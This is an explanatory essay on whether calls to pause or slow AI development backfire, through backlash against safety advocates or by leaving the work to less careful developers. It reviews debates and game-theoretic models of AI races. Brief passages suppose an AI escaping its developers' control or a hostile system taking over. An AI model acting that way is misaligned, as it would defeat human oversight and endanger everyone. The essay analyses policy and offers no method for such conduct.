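# Do Calls to Slow Dangerous AI Backfire? Backlash and the Question of Who Keeps Building

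## What slowdown advocates propose and the two worries about it

A call to slow artificial intelligence is a public demand that companies or governments pause the development of advanced AI, ban it, slow it or make it conditional on safety. Most people who make such calls believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, if developers build very capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. Many who share that belief still think the demand is a mistake. Some of them expect a backlash in which politicians, AI researchers and the public will dismiss the whole subject of AI safety as alarmism or dislike of technology, leaving safety concerns with less support than before. Others expect a selection effect in which the developers who take the danger seriously will hold back and the work will pass to developers who don't, perhaps in another country or in secret.

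Either worry can be right while the other is wrong. A scientist who quietly turns down a job at a frontier lab (a company whose AI models are among the most capable of the day) provokes no backlash because she makes no public demand, but the lab may hire someone less careful. A petition that every lab ignores doesn't change who builds AI, but it may still make its signatories look foolish.

### What "slowing AI" covers

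Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed three forms of slowing down AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The first is any reduction in the general speed of AI progress, for example through a fall in funding. The second is a shift of people and money away from the work that leads most directly to dangerous systems. The third is a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which she noted might mean a permanent end to systems that are dangerous by nature.

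Her list has no separate entries for two proposals that now dominate the public argument, a fixed pause and a ban. A fixed pause stops work for a stated time. It became the best-known version a few months later, when an open letter of March 2023 asked for six months. A ban forbids a kind of system indefinitely. In practice, a ban and a conditional halt can be hard to tell apart, because a safety condition that nobody knows how to meet works as a ban until somebody meets it.

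Advocates also disagree about whether to stop at all. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* was written after well-publicised failures of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic. It accepts that safety work needs time to catch up but argues that slowing progress is more sensible than stopping it completely.

These proposals carry different risks. A foundation can move its grants from capability research to safety research without announcing it, which gives opponents little to attack, while a demand for a ban has to be public to have any effect. The order is nearly reversed for the selection risk, that careless developers gain ground while careful ones hold back. An enforced ban on everyone prevents this, but a voluntary pause binds only the labs willing to join, and those are probably the careful ones. So it matters a great deal whether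 an advocate wants a unilateral halt, by one company or country regardless of what others do, or a mutual one that starts when rivals agree to it.

Grace thought that people in her own circle would discuss "differential progress", or coordinating later, when companies deploy their systems, but avoided talking about trying to "slow down AI" now. If she was right, some of the fear of backlash is about the policy's name rather than its content.

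### The backlash worry

The backlash worry is that when somebody calls for a slowdown, opponents will label them an alarmist, doomer or Luddite. People who hear the label would then give less credence to AI safety concerns in general, including those of researchers who never asked anyone to slow down. Legislators and companies would end up adopting weaker safety measures than they would have without the call.

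Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected an attempt to slow AI through regulation to fail, because nearly everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to do active harm, by leading AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". The first prediction is about the public and the second is about AI researchers. Voters might welcome a slowdown that AI researchers resent, or the other way round, so it means little to talk about "credibility" without specifying with whom.

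Loss of credibility also differs from counter-mobilisation, in which opponents respond to a call with organised spending, lobbying or campaigning. An industry has most reason to spend money against a demand that looks likely to succeed. A campaign can therefore lose in a legislature while public support for its cause holds steady or grows. Such a defeat would show that the call had drawbacks, but not that anyone had stopped believing in the danger.

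The label "Luddite" comes from English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began it, and cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire followed. They had worked with machines all their lives, and they objected to particular employers who used particular machines to cut wages and make shoddy goods. In Nottinghamshire they often smashed those employers' frames and left others standing. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men after trials at York in January 1813. In the twentieth century writers revived the name as a general term for people who resist new technology. C. P. Snow, in his 1959 lecture on the "two cultures", called literary intellectuals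 natural Luddites. A few critics of technology adopted the name with pride, among them Chellis Glendinning, who published notes towards a "neo-Luddite manifesto" in 1990. In arguments over AI, people nearly always use it as an insult, to accuse someone of opposing technology as such.

Grace answers the charge of Luddism by arguing that refusing one technology does not amount to refusing technology in general. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of what human minds do) is likely to destroy the world, she writes, then leaving it out of one's plans for the future is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. Her reasoning seems right, but the backlash worry is about what audiences will conclude, and the charge can persuade them even if it is a bad argument.

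### The selection worry

This worry begins with abstention, a decision by a person, laboratory or country not to do work that it considers dangerous. Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers in a field are careful, and that 20 of them leave. The careful share drops from 40 to 25 per cent, but the field has also lost a fifth of its people and may well move more slowly. Whether the danger goes up or down depends on how fast newcomers replace those who left, and on how much a careful minority can achieve from inside the field. The next step is displacement, in which work that the careful have given up, or that a government has restricted, starts again in other countries, other firms or secret programmes.

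Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could kill everyone, made a related point about companies in 2022. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed away, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This is a claim that abstention is futile, since it would delay the outcome by about a year and change little else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same attitude without adopting it. In his description, scientists tell a policymaker that if a technology is feasible, someone will develop it regardless of her scruples. The selection worry is the stronger claim that the world ends up worse off if careful developers abstain than if they carry on.

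Each link in the two chains is a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown call brings a hostile label | Critics use the label more after a call, and more for people who ask for a slowdown than for people who only describe the risk | Critics use it just as freely for safety researchers who ask for no slowdown |
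| The label costs safety concerns credibility | People who see the call or the label, assigned at random, trust safety concerns less than people who don't | Trust holds or rises, or falls only among people who already disagreed |
| Lost credibility weakens policy | Legislators or companies drop measures and give alarmism as the reason, and comparable measures survive where no call was made | Measures pass, or fail because of money or national rivalry while public support stays high |
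| The careful abstain more than the careless | People and labs that stop have a better safety record than those that go on | Those who stop resemble those who stay, or worried researchers mostly stay |
| The less careful take over the work | Replacements arrive quickly and spend less on safety | The field shrinks, or the departures push those who remain towards more caution |
| The work moves abroad or into secrecy | Restricted research grows elsewhere by about as much as it falls at home | It falls everywhere, or other countries copy the restriction |

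Some of these are much easier to check than others. Researchers can run a randomised survey in an afternoon to test how a label affects credibility, although an effect measured minutes after people read a paragraph may not last. Secret programmes are much harder to check because a well-kept one can stay hidden from outsiders, sometimes for decades, so finding no evidence of one is little reason to conclude that none exists. Effects on policy are also hard to check, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the call to slow down.

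### From relinquishment to differential progress

Both worries are older than the present AI industry. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious user could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought this was possible because the United States had already renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

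Joy expected the Luddite label. His essay discusses a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Joy called Kaczynski a criminal and a Luddite, but added that saying so did not refute his argument.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy to write, replied most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that broad relinquishment would forfeit enormous medical and economic benefits and that only a totalitarian state could enforce it. Even then, he thought, it would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would carry on without oversight while responsible scientists lost the knowledge they needed to build defences. Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building nanomachines that can replicate in the natural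 environment. He and Joy disagreed about how broad a ban could be before it defeated itself, and neither had measurements to settle the question.

A decade later, writers on AI risk were looking for a policy that escaped the dilemma. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled runaway in machine intelligence could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. To improve the odds of control, they proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. For AI, progress on safety should outpace progress on capability. Because this plan doesn't require anyone to stop, it draws less opposition than a ban, but it also lets those doing capability research set its pace.

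Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, took up the idea in his 2013 essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He thought more reflection benefits everyone because a slower, more deliberate world gives all values a better chance. But he warned against "selective reflectiveness", in which the people chasing fast breakthroughs keep their pace while the rest of society slows down to think. Cautious people would then be less likely to win the race, and matters might get worse. He wanted all parties in all countries to recognize the problem.

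Tomasik then applied the warning to the United States and China and found it weaker than it first appears. If only the United States slowed its technology, China might have more control over the future, and he guessed that this would be slightly worse, given its more authoritarian government and lesser concern for animals. But he thought this loss was very small compared with the global effect of the pace of technology. Most non-military technology crosses borders, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow the world somewhat. In military technology, the United States tends to set the pace, and if it slowed down, other countries would face less pressure to keep up. This last argument reverses the selection worry, since the followers may slow down too when the leader abstains. Tomasik offered it as a guess, and it fits a country with a wide lead better than one whose rivals are close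 behind.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, was the most systematic review of the period. It sorted proposals into those that change society, those that constrain an AI from outside and those that shape its motives from within. It rejected relinquishment as unworkable, arguing that nobody had ever permanently given up a general technology with so many uses, but kept regulation among the options worth pursuing in the near term. The historical argument has force against a permanent ban on AI in general, but much less against a one-year pause or a halt to one type of system, which make up most of what later advocates have asked for.

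### Alexander and Grace

The fullest exchange on the subject took place in 2022. That August, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" He opened, in a passage also carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), by asking readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community" who attend the same parties. He compared this to AI, where two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest builders. He also set out the case for hostility. People who think unaligned AI could end the world might glare a little at friends who go into capability research, or press for burdensome regulation, since Europe's rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had in effect stopped those industries.

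He then gave reasons against it. Pressure from safety advocates would fall hardest on the United States and on the companies most willing to listen, so reckless builders would reach superintelligence first. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach it in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He was assuming that a slowdown would delay superintelligence by years, and asking whether the delay would justify a worse builder. He thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach, though he conceded the point to policy people who asked whether it was harder than solving alignment. His other reason was that safety researchers had friends inside the AI companies who helped to get safety taken seriously there, and who would see agitation as betrayal.

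Grace replied in December. She denied that the situation was clearly a race, and worked through simple games in which whether it is wise to build depends on how likely the result is to kill the builder. She also objected to the word "we". If only fear of China keeps America from accepting limits, then China is well placed to propose mutual ones, and someone might tell it so. She pointed out that countries with quite different cultures had held back from cloning or genetically altering people without any explicit agreement, even though an early mover might have gained an advantage. Shared information and stigma can produce much of the restraint that people expect only from a treaty.

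She responded more sharply to the worry that calling for a slowdown would betray friends in AI research. AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, she wrote, and the median researcher in surveys puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent, so a push for caution serves many of them. She added that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She argued that safety advocates who fear retaliation should say "we might get punished" instead of calling their advocacy "defection", which presumes they are in the wrong. People outside the AI safety community have just as much at stake, she wrote, and could call for a slowdown without betraying anyone.

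This answers the charge of disloyalty well but the strategic worry only partly, because advocates who lose their influence inside the labs have lost it whether or not they deserved to. Leaving the call to outsiders helps only if AI companies can distinguish the outsiders from the researchers who work inside the companies. Social scientists study a version of this question as the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderates, which can be positive or negative. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, published later by AI Impacts, suggests that safety researchers and capability researchers had been so close because both hope for a technological utopia, whereas environmentalists and oil companies share no such goal. People with that hope are unlikely to be Luddites, and Grace noticed that some of them found it painful even to appear to side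 with Luddites.

The best objections to Grace came from other people worried about AI. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that slowing down could create an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving while the most advanced projects wait. The eventual jump in capability would then be larger, making it easier for a hostile system to take over. He also thought that slowdown measures would tend to penalise the safety-conscious. For example, if public pressure led to limits on computing power for companies that say they are building AGI, the limits would apply to firms with AGI safety teams but not to firms that dismiss the idea of AGI and claim to be making powerful tools. Grace's remarks about China do not answer this objection, because it applies even without a foreign rival. It does depend on how legislators draft the rule, since a limit on the computing power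 used to train any model, whatever the company calls it, would cover both kinds of firm.

Others disputed Grace's optimism about persuasion. She had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including drivers and a make-up artist, and suspected that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community. One reader replied that friends and family reacted as if the idea were crazy. Both are anecdotes, and surveys are a better guide. Another criticism was that if doubling the speed of safety research takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI, advocates with limited resources should choose the research, which does not make an enemy of a powerful industry. That argument is sound if its premise is true, but nobody in the exchange had estimated what either would take.

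Alexander's position has shifted since. In 2023 he wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds by a lot, though he feared a world that never built AI. In a later essay, which *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises, he argued that America had roughly ten times China's computing power and that safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, so it would hardly lose anyone a race. Those figures support his case for regulation but not for a halt, during which a rival that keeps building chip factories may narrow the gap considerably.

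Later he wrote a dialogue in which a supporter of a mutual, verified pause tries to discuss it with an opponent who keeps insisting that the supporter wants America to stop alone. Several readers thought the opponent was a caricature and offered better objections. One was that both governments might sign a treaty with weak inspections, each intending to cheat, and move their best work into classified programmes. Outside safety researchers could then study only the last public model, while the secret models became less and less like it. Another reader replied that even this would slow things down, since a secret project earns no revenue from customers and cannot improve its systems by testing them on the public.

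## Models of who develops a technology when careful developers abstain

Careful developers who abstain may leave the work to less careful people, but they may also give safety research more time. The following example, the author's own, uses invented numbers to compare these two effects.

Suppose that careful and careless developers put equal effort into a technology, that one of them will finish it in year 10, and that each group is equally likely to finish first. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if a careful developer finishes first and 30 per cent if a careless one does, so the average risk is 20 per cent. If the careful developers leave, half the effort remains, so the work takes until year 20 and a careless developer is certain to finish it. But safety researchers gain ten years, and if their discoveries cut the risk at a continuous rate of r a year over that time, it falls from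 30 per cent to 30% × e^(−10r). This is below 20 per cent only if r is more than about 4 per cent a year. Leaving raises the risk to about 25 per cent if r is 2 per cent a year, and lowers it to about 13 per cent if r is 8 per cent a year.

The answer changes a lot if the labs can replace the people who left. Suppose they hire enough careless newcomers to make up half the lost effort. The work then finishes after a little more than 13 years, and r has to exceed 12 per cent. If they make up all of it, the technology still arrives in year 10, the risk is 30 per cent, and no rate of safety progress can help because there is no extra time. (If the newcomers are as careful as the people they replace, the departure makes no difference at all.)

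The other assumption to vary is that careless developers carry on as before when careful ones leave. They may have been hurrying because a rival was close behind, and without that rival they might put in less effort or take more care. If their own risk drops from 30 per cent to below 20 per cent, the careful developers' departure has made the world safer even if safety research makes no progress.

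| After the careful developers leave | Year of completion | Yearly fall in risk needed for leaving to help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces them | 20 | 4% |
| Careless newcomers make up half the lost effort | 13.3 | 12% |
| Careless newcomers make up all of it | 10 | No rate is enough |
| Nobody replaces them, and the careless cut their effort by a quarter | 26.7 | 2.4% |
| Nobody replaces them, and the careless cut their effort by half | 40 | 1.4% |

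The rate r may depend on who leaves. Careful developers who move into full-time safety research will raise it. But if useful safety research needs access to the newest systems, and only careless developers still have that access, r could fall close to zero. That would be an extreme case of what Tomasik feared, where cautious people slow down and nobody else does. The example also leaves out any benefits the technology would have brought during the delay.

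### Would somebody else take the job?

People often say that refusing a job at an AI lab is pointless because the lab will hire the next applicant. The strictest version of this replaceability argument assumes a fixed number of jobs and a queue of equally able candidates. Under these assumptions, a refusal changes who works at the lab but not how fast it moves. If a careful candidate refuses and a careless one takes the job, the lab becomes slightly more dangerous.

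In an ordinary supply-and-demand model, newcomers replace only part of the labour lost when a worker withdraws. Pay rises a little, which attracts some new applicants and leads employers to hire slightly fewer people. The size of each response is measured by an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of workers available or wanted when pay changes by 1 per cent. The share of the lost labour that newcomers replace is the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the two elasticities. If they are equal, newcomers replace half. If supply has an elasticity of 2 and demand 0.5, newcomers replace 80 per cent, and in the worked example r would have to exceed 36 per cent a year.

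Some employees are probably harder to replace than others. Few people can do the work of a leading researcher, and higher pay won't produce more of them within a year, so losing one may slow a lab noticeably. An engineer with common skills is easier to replace, and over a decade universities can train more people for both jobs. A careful employee may also persuade colleagues to delay a release, which a replacement who is just as good at programming may never try to do.

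### Racing to the Precipice

In the worked example, care is mostly a fixed trait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models it as a choice that depends on the competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster.

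A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning but takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, those cases occur only one time in n, so teams have less reason to be careful as the field grows. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its choice alone, each team's safety level is μ/(en), or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. At full enmity (e = 1) and with μ = 2, two teams take complete precautions. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60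 per cent.

Knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same values of e and μ, the formulas give no risk if capabilities are unknown, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own and 42 per cent if they are public. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If capabilities are public, the leader adopts only as much safety as it can while staying ahead, so it cuts safety most when the runner-up is close. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk was always lowest when capabilities were unknown, though public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ were both low.

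When one team withdraws, only the number of teams changes. At full enmity and with μ = 2, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent if capabilities are unknown, and from 67 to 61 per cent if they are public. When each team knows only its own capability, a withdrawal can raise the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 72 to 56 per cent if μ is 1, but raises it from about 1.3 to 3 per cent if μ is 5.

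The effect of a withdrawal also depends on which team leaves, which the average does not show. When capabilities are public and the runner-up leaves, the leader has a bigger margin and can be safer and still stay ahead. If the leader leaves a field of three or more, the runner-up takes the lead, and its margin over the next team is on average the same as the old leader's. Under the model's assumptions, then, a leader does not reduce the expected risk by withdrawing.

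The model supports the view that fewer competitors usually means less danger, but it can't settle the worry that abstention leaves development to the careless. Its teams all have the same values and would behave identically in the same position, so it can't represent careful teams leaving while careless ones stay. It also doesn't represent time, so delay has no value in it. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge, which reduces the number of competitors without removing anyone careful.

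Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that risk rises with the number of competitors, using a different model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the arrival of AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Each company can find this "somebody else will do it" argument convincing, even though acting on it together produces an outcome that none of them wants.

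In this model, a careful firm can also stay in the race and credibly commit to moving more cautiously, which should slow its competitors too. A government project that puts safety first can also improve the outcome in some conditions. If a careful newcomer can make a race safer, losing a careful firm can presumably make it more dangerous, although it also leaves one fewer competitor. The effect may depend largely on who gets the departing firm's chips and staff. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can still reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but they increase it when the number of firms is above the critical number.

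### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous project may go ahead even if nobody is competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries all want what is best for the world, and each could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that the risks are too great, but one concludes the opposite and releases the particles, which cools the planet for everyone.

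If each of N actors has an independent chance q of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 5 per cent and N at 20, that is 64 per cent. Even if the actors' judgements are unbiased on average, the project will happen too often, because the most optimistic actor decides whether it goes ahead. Auctions have the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

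One actor's abstention makes very little difference here, since with 19 actors instead of 20, the chance that at least one goes ahead only falls to 62 per cent. Even this overstates the benefit, because an actor who has already judged the project harmful would not have gone ahead anyway. Persuasion is far more effective. If a public warning reduced every actor's chance of error from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the twenty goes ahead would fall to 18 per cent. The curse is therefore a reason to doubt that quiet refusal achieves much, but it can also be a reason to call for a slowdown, provided that people believe the call.

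How well the formula fits AI depends on N. If only four companies could afford to build a dangerous system, the chance would be about 19 per cent at the original error rate. The errors are also probably not independent, because companies that read the same research and hire from the same universities are likely to make the same mistakes. The chance that exactly one of them gets it wrong is therefore smaller than the formula implies.

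Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the curse also works in reverse when any single actor can block something good, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council. If a beneficial moratorium needs twenty countries to agree, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the moratorium fails 64 per cent of the time. An agreement that needs only the few countries able to build the technology is much more likely to succeed.

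As a remedy, they proposed that actors in this position defer to the group, for instance by majority vote among those able to carry out the project. An actor who can't consult the others should set a higher threshold for acting alone. In one version of their model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when their estimate of the project's value is above neutral by at least one standard deviation of the estimate's error. But they noticed that a vote among those able to act favours enthusiasts, because it leaves out people who chose not to develop the ability, thinking the project a bad idea. Careful AI researchers who quit the field would lose their say in the same way.

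The main objection to deference is historical. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries, so it is unclear whether deference would have done more good than harm. They answered that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it was useful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. But that history comes from projects whose failures humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about a project that could kill everyone.

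### What a rival does after one firm stops

The formula for the curse assumes that each actor decides alone, but companies watch each other, and one company's decision to stop may change what its rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms, each of which keeps advancing a technology until it chooses to stop for good. Each advance increases a firm's profits and reduces its rival's, but it may also set off a disaster that ends the profits of both. Only further development carries this risk, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built.

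If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends in good time from the firms' point of view. It ends when one more advance would add less to profits, proportionally, than to the risk of losing everything. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone, so neither goes further, even without an agreement. This gives some support to the idea that developers slow down when nobody is pressing them. But the last firm still goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and both firms count only their lost profits, so they may stop well after the point that would be best for the public.

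Without good information, this restraint can break down. When news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also examined firms that suspect their rival of being a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since at moderate trust it can tempt a firm to wait to see its rival stop first. People who call a careful lab's pause pointless because its competitors are reckless are in effect claiming that the world is in the low-trust case.

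Two months later, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and start again. In this model safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. The danger therefore continues after a pause until safety knowledge catches up with what the firms have already built, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* a pause removed the danger at once.

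In one of their numerical examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety research, and the result depends on how its rival responds. If the rival catches up and then keeps to the same pace, both are permanently safe. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 (as a multiple of its initial rate of profit) by slowing until the rival draws level and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make a profit-seeking firm reject the slowdown.

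The possible outcomes depend on the hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster would strike if both firms raced, suitably averaged over the race. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, and β the loss from its rival's. If both firms keep to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Lasting restraint is impossible if the hazard is below this value. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium of the main type studied, in which firms respond only to the current positions. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.

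In the example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of top speed, the boundaries would be 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at a much lower level of danger because firms give up less by waiting for it. This is a reason to fund such research beyond its direct effect on the risk in the example.

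Secrecy makes restraint harder here too. If companies keep new models private for a while before release, one can exceed the agreed pace and build a lead before its rival finds out. At moderate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that independent evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals raised the danger in their model. The results differ because their teams choose a level of safety once and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they can give up or how desperate they should be. When firms can react, they can use information to punish cheating and reward restraint. AI companies release systems every few months and adjust to what competitors do, so the models that allow reactions seem closer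 to their situation. Even so, a company that learns how close its rival is may hurry.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" usually treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes this. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for two countries that could build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks.

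Each of the two countries either races or pauses. If a country that races wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, with terrible results for both. A country that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. In the formulas, one country still wins when both pause, so "pause" here means slower, completely safe development rather than a lasting halt. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss of control is worth −C. In the harshest version of the game, a country whose rival wins safely gets 0.

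For two equally capable countries in a fairly predictable contest, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. If C is above about 8.9, a country prefers to pause even if its rival races.

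More uncertainty in the contest helps. When Roussel and colleagues doubled it, the two thresholds dropped to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. They describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but mathematically it makes the winner harder to predict, so a country gains less by cutting corners. A smaller prize for winning also lowers the thresholds.

One outcome, called Subversion, closely matches the selection worry. Suppose that the leading country would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Yet the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both had raced, because the careful leader still wins more often than not. This result depends on the leader continuing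 some work during its pause. If it stopped altogether, the follower would be the only developer left and the risk would return to 15 per cent.

The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. It makes a good case that a moratorium could serve a country's interests under some conditions, but a weaker one that those conditions are near. It cites open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. These show concern, but not whether any government would put C at 1 or at 10. Roussel and colleagues themselves wrote that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

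They also listed simplifications that could change the result. In their model, countries choose only once, agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and have no internal politics, and the loser never builds its own system. They expected that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They wrote that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, includes some of what their model omits, such as the returns that countries earn before AGI arrives and their beliefs about when it will arrive.

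### Which quantities decide the answer

In these models, whether abstention helps or harms depends most on how other developers respond. If careless developers fully replace those who leave, abstention is harmful however fast safety research advances, but a large enough change in the behaviour of those who stay makes it helpful even if safety research makes no progress. The second most important factor is the difference in care between those who leave and those who stay, since without one there is no selection effect. The speed of safety research decides whether abstention helps only when replacement is partial and rivals carry on much as before.

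Few of these quantities are based on measurements. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk in the moratorium model after looking at surveys of researchers' opinions, and they left the cost of catastrophe as a free variable. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate enmity or how much speed a team gains by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh picked their numbers to illustrate what can happen.

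Some of the quantities in these models could be measured, at least roughly. Labour economists estimate elasticities of supply and demand in many occupations, and could try the same for AI researchers. They could use publications and patents to trace research that moves from one country to another. They could also observe whether competitors slow down after one company announces a pause, although it is hard to know what those competitors would have done otherwise. The rate at which safety research reduces the risk is the hardest to estimate, because it concerns the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

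## Experiments on alarming messages and radical demands

The backlash worry is easier to test than the selection worry, because researchers can randomly choose who hears a warning and then ask everyone the same questions. Since only chance separates those who heard the warning from those who didn't, any sizeable difference in their answers is probably due to the warning. Researchers have run such experiments on warnings about AI, warnings about climate change and news of disruptive protests. The AI experiments usually vary how the danger is described, and seldom compare a warning that demands a slowdown with one that doesn't.

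A warning can go wrong by making people doubt the danger, or by making them dislike whoever raised it even though they believe in the danger as much as before. That dislike hurts the campaigners, but it damages AI safety more widely only if it spreads to the message or to other people working on the problem.

### Warnings about AI

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five headlines and opening sentences about existential risks. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that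 the groups' headlines differed in content but not in tone.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
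| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capacity to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

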